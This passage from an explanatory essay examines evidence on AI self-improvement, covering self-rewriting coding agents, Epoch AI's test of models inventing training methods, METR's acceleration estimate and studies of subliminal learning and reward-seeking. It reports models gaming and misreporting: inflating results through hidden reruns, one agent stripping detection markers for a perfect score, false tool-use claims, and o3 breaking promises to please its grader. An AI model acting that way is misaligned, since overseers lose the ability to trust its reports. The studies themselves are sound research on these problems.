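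These results concern the hardest cases, and many useful cases are easier. Programs already solve large scheduling and circuit-design problems that look intractable in theory. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real-world problems that would need a general fast method. A mind may also be able to change the problem. If it can't find the shortest route between a thousand cities, for example, it can accept one that is 1 per cent longer.

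### Two supposed limits that fell in October 2026

Many beliefs about what computers can't do are conjectures. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do in the list −7, 2, 3, 5. A list of 1,000 numbers contains about 166 million groups of three, but the textbook method takes only around n² steps for n numbers, or a million steps for this list. Another concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook method for this problem takes around n³ steps for n points.

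Researchers have found small improvements to both methods, but none that reduces the exponents of 2 and 3. The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses hold that nobody ever will. Kuszmaul, Mathialagan and Vassilevska Williams have called the limit on 3SUM a "long-standing barrier". In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch wrote that people believe these hypotheses mainly because many have tried to find faster methods and failed, which he noted is not mathematical evidence.

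*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended. Claude also checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

Earlier work had reduced both problems to finding which pairs of sets, from a chosen list of pairs, have a member in common. One could check the listed pairs one at a time, or use matrix multiplication to check all possible pairs at once, including many not on the list. The new algorithm starts with a 1982 method of matrix multiplication that breaks a large multiplication into many small ones, then skips every small one that contributes only to answers for unlisted pairs. The answers for listed pairs share so many of the remaining steps that the total work is less than one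 step for each possible pair. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas, without success.

The exponents improve very little. The last column shows how large n has to be before the smaller exponent halves the number of steps, if the methods are otherwise equally efficient.

| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | n needed to halve the work |
|---|---|---|---|
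| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | About 10³⁷⁶ |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | About 10⁶⁰² |

With a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would reduce the running time by less than 2 per cent if all else were equal. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants in the new method "enormous", so it is potentially impractical in its present form.

They also listed related problems that their method didn't affect, but the conjectured limits for some of these were beaten within weeks. One such problem, a generalisation of 3SUM, is to decide whether k numbers in a list add up to zero. Chan, Itakura and colleagues beat the conjectured limit for every odd k in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026).

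Another was the strong form of the exponential time hypothesis. The basic hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles, which have n yes-or-no choices and many conditions that each involve three of them, grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's refutation of the basic hypothesis also refutes the strong one. Anthropic separately found a refutation. Its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model produced it using 14 million tokens, or small pieces of text, without human input.

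This had even less practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a puzzle.

These cases are good evidence that a limit people infer from their own failures may not exist. They give little reason to doubt Landauer's limit or the light-speed limit, which rest on well-tested physics. They also don't show that most hard problems will become easy. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow notes that OpenAI's models solved under 10 per cent of the open problems they were given before a large release of results that month.

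3SUM still has a limit, because any method has to read all n numbers. The best possible exponent is therefore between 1 and 1.9992. Gasarch suggests 1.5 as a new conjecture, though an AI may beat that too. If the best possible exponent is 1.999, the old hypothesis was false but almost right for practical purposes. If it is 1, a list of a billion numbers might eventually take about a billion times fewer steps than with the textbook method.

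### Diminishing returns

Progress can become impractical long before it reaches a ceiling. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord says that each halving of the error in the AI systems he was discussing took a million times as much computation. At that rate, four halvings, which reduce the error to a sixteenth, would take 10²⁴ times as much. A 20-watt machine that improved only in this way, with no gain in efficiency, would then need about 5 per cent of the Sun's power output.

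Halving an agent's error rate can still double the length of task it can manage. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 0.5 per cent, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 138 steps. Whether this justifies a million times the computation depends on what the longer tasks can achieve.

Computation has also become cheaper. In *carl shulman on dwarkesh podcast june 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that computing per dollar has risen a millionfold, even though each doubling has been harder to achieve than the one before. On Ord's figures, that entire rise would be enough to halve the error only once. A better algorithm could achieve the same reduction with much less computation, so Ord's figures apply only to improvement through added computation.

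Diminishing returns and physical limits both count against the assumption that gains add up indefinitely, at least for a mind with a fixed supply of matter and energy. They are much weaker objections to the next few improvements. On the earlier assumptions, a machine at Landauer's limit would do 7,000 times as much as a brain on the same power, and its designers would have passed the human level long before reaching that point. But limits on prediction already matter in weather forecasting, and a more intelligent successor won't help much with a detailed forecast for a day next year.

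## Experiments and observations of AI that helps build AI

Experiments are a better guide than the limits of physics to whether AI systems can improve themselves now, because computers are still very far from those limits. Some experiments measure whether AI systems can make more capable AI systems. Others measure whether a model's traits persist when people train it further or use its output to train another model.

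### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests its changes instead. It works on coding agents, each made up of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the first agent was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

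The system repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. That agent edits its own code, guided by a record of problems it failed to solve.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive helps the system escape the kind of local peak that Chalmers described. A system that always modifies its best agent can get stuck on such a peak, but this one can go back to a weaker agent and try different changes.

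After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to try several solutions and choose among them.

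Luck can't explain gains this large. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 20 per cent and each tried 200 problems, the luckiest would score about 27 per cent. In another version of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes, and the gains were smaller. So the improved agents seem to have been better at making improvements, which is some evidence for the self-amplifying capacity Chalmers proposed looking for, though the experiment covered only one skill and a few dozen rounds.

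The Huxley–Gödel Machine, from researchers at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, chooses which agent to modify in a different way. It judges each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, because an agent that scores well may have poor descendants. The following invented example uses a simple average.

| Agent | Its own score | Its descendants' scores | Average for the clade |
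|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 and 45 | 48 |
| B | 40 | 52 and 58 | 50 |

A system that chose agents only by their own scores would modify A, but B's line is more promising. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* notes the researchers' proof that, under some assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from the few descendants it has tested.

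On 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the Huxley–Gödel Machine raised its agent's score from 40 to 56.7 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, given the same starting agent, reached 53.3 per cent. The difference is two problems and could easily be chance, although the Huxley–Gödel Machine also used less than half the computing time. An agent developed with a small model, GPT-5 mini, also performed well when the researchers switched it to the larger GPT-5, so the improvements did more than work around one model's weaknesses.

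In both systems, the agents rewrote the program around the language model but did not change the billions of learned numbers inside it, which produce most of the system's reasoning. Improving the surrounding program can make an agent more capable, but only up to a limit unless the model also improves. These experiments don't show how close the agents came to that limit.

### Trying to invent a training method

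To improve the model itself, an AI would have to find better ways to train it. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do this, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to each invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Each model could use 3,000 hours on specialised chips, equivalent to running one chip for about four months, but had no internet access.

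Epoch AI compared techniques from two AI models, Sol and Fable 5, with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but neither model had seen the paper. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over an already strong method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and counted only what the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods available to Sol. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

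Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the ones that scored well. If a method's scores typically vary by one point around an average, the best of 20 runs will be almost two points above that average even if the method improves nothing. The models' recorded reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up.

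This matters when an AI builds a successor, because someone has to show that the new design is better. A series of AIs that mistook lucky results for improvements could report progress at every step without making any. The same problem makes AI research less useful to people, because they have to check everything.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also had trouble carrying out a known idea. They had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and remembered details of it, but neither matched the original. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results.

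The test set a high standard, however, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and many human ideas don't. A human team with the same computing time and no internet might also have failed to match it. One task can't represent all of AI research, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected the results. According to the article, most tests of AI research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, unlike much of real research.

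### The pace of progress at Anthropic

An AI that can't do research alone may still speed up human researchers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. It studied internal test results, computing use, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

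Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

"Twice as fast" also holds only if equal steps on the index represent equal progress. METR notes that Anthropic's models are close to the top of more and more of the benchmarks, and that the link between the index and wider ability is uncertain.

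The estimate is relevant to self-improvement only if AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. By this estimate, if the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 without AI's help.

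Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

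METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These are good reasons to trust METR's honesty, but they don't allow anyone else to repeat its calculations.

METR's estimate and Epoch AI's test can both be right, because a team can work twice as fast without any AI inventing a training method. If AI instantly did half of the work on each new model, and people did the other half at their usual speed, the pace would double. A tenfold increase would likewise require AI to do nine tenths of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

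### Whether the acceleration will compound

A single doubling in a laboratory's pace of progress could be a one-time gain or the first of many. Suppose a laboratory used to make one unit of progress a year. If AI doubles the pace only once, the laboratory makes 10 units in five years. If each year's models double the pace again, it makes 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 units, for a total of 62. Only the second case matches Chalmers's argument, in which each generation is better at making the next.

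Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion, partly because METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This matters because diminishing returns could cancel the gains from a faster pace. But the evidence that Anthropic removed includes details of the bottlenecks, and a laboratory may not see a bottleneck until it reaches it.

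Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company can meet by either observing such acceleration or expecting it. Cotra explains that the rate of progress must be twice the fastest the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that the speedup must be plausibly connected with AI. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

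### Who chooses the successor's goals

At Anthropic, people decide what each new model should be like, however much AI helps to build it. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine have even less control over their successors. An agent can rewrite its own code, but *Darwin Godel Machine* states that no agent can change how the system chooses parents or maintains the archive. Successive agents keep working towards high test scores because a fixed program outside them selects for those scores, not because each agent deliberately passes on a goal.

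Even under this control, one agent raised its score in a way the researchers didn't want. Agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that tests code, when they hadn't. The researchers had the system try to fix this problem, and they used special markers in the agents' records to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

To test directly whether a mind can pass on its goals, researchers would let a model decide how to train a more capable one, then put both in situations that could reveal differences between their goals. Experiments in which people control the training test only whether a trait survives training or changes along with ability.

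### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that one language model can pick up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone. Sometimes the student also names cats as its favourite animal, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In one of Cloud and colleagues' tests, a student's chance of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

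Cloud and colleagues found that a trait usually passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. A toy example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model has two internal settings, a and b, which both start at 0. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, while its fondness for cats depends only on b. Training has raised the teacher's b to 1, so its a + b is 1. A student that starts with both settings at 0 and learns to match the teacher's numbers will, under the usual method of training, raise each setting to 1/2. It ends up half as fond of cats as the teacher, although it was trained only on numbers. If the student were built differently, so that its fondness for cats depended on a third setting, learning to match the numbers would not change that fondness.

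This could help with a problem Salib raises, that an AI would have to find its goal among billions of learned numbers before passing it on. A teacher whose ordinary output carries its traits doesn't have to find them. But it would also pass on traits it didn't want its successor to have, and nobody could find and remove them by reading the data.

The effect requires a shared base model, which makes it much less useful to an agent trying to build a more capable successor. A large advance in ability often involves training a new model from scratch, and Cloud and colleagues' results give the least reason to expect traits to carry over in that case. A liking for cats is also very different from a final goal that guides a model's plans.

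Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and they and others found it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that needs less computation because it leaves a model's existing numbers unchanged and adjusts a much smaller set of added ones. If that is right, a builder who trained all of a successor's numbers in the ordinary way couldn't rely on the effect. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training procedure, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains the results with its models.

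### Models that side with their grader

Much recent language model training uses reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend will behave the same way as one that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

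Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often the copies broke it.

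| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain even the smaller difference. A further comparison suggests that the later version was not simply more influenced by any document it read. On a range of coding tests, Højmark and colleagues also set users' preferences against those of the company's leaders, leaving the grader out. The models' responses to these conflicts changed little during training, while their tendency to side with the grader grew.

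They used documents because a capable model that reads about a grader in its instructions may recognise that it is being tested. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. A model that doesn't suspect a test can be quite open about its reasons. One late version of o3 noticed that a user wanted an odd number while a hidden note rewarded even ones, and decided to give an even one.

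Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results count against the assumption that a builder can raise a model's ability without changing its goals. OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, and what the model acted on changed too. But the run left out the safety training that developers normally use to shape a model's behaviour, so the results don't show that ability and goals can't be separated. They also don't establish that the model's final goal changed. Højmark and colleagues say that a model might please its grader as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and that their method can't distinguish the two.

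Reinforcement learning may also not always produce this effect. In December 2026, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. It could depend on how much training a model gets, how varied the tasks are, or how well the model understands that it has a grader.

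### Why training spreads some traits

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training should favour reasoning about the grader over habits that happen to earn reward. It hypothesises that more varied training makes such reasoning more likely to emerge.

This is a rough version of the argument, with invented numbers. Suppose a model starts out 100 times as likely to use a habit suited to the task as to reason about what the grader wants. Both approaches always succeed, and each round of training adds 10 per cent to the weight of every approach that could have earned the reward in that round. After 100 rounds on a single kind of task, the habit is still 100 times as likely, because both weights have grown equally. If the same 100 rounds are instead spread evenly over 50 kinds of task that each need a different habit, each habit grows for only two rounds, while reasoning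 about the grader works on every task and grows for all 100. It ends up more than 100 times as likely as any of the habits.

A strategy that is very rare at first can therefore win if the training is varied enough. In the model used in *Physics of RL*, the boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so if reasoning about the grader starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly fixed factor makes up for it.

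Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to make such arguments more rigorous. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. It too predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

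This resembles lumpenspace's claim that selection favours general aims over a narrow one like making paperclips, but it works within a single training run, without a long competition between rivals. Doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy, like pleasing the grader, because it works across many tasks whenever the grader rewards it. The outcome therefore depends partly on how often the grader makes mistakes. If a grader wrongly rewards 5 per cent of attempts that only look correct, a model that targets the grader can collect rewards that a model following the developers' intentions can't.

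A builder could try to protect a successor's goals by training it on fewer kinds of tasks, but intelligence, in the sense of achieving goals across many situations, probably requires varied training. A better grader would avoid that trade-off, but it would have to judge work that became harder to check as successors became more capable.
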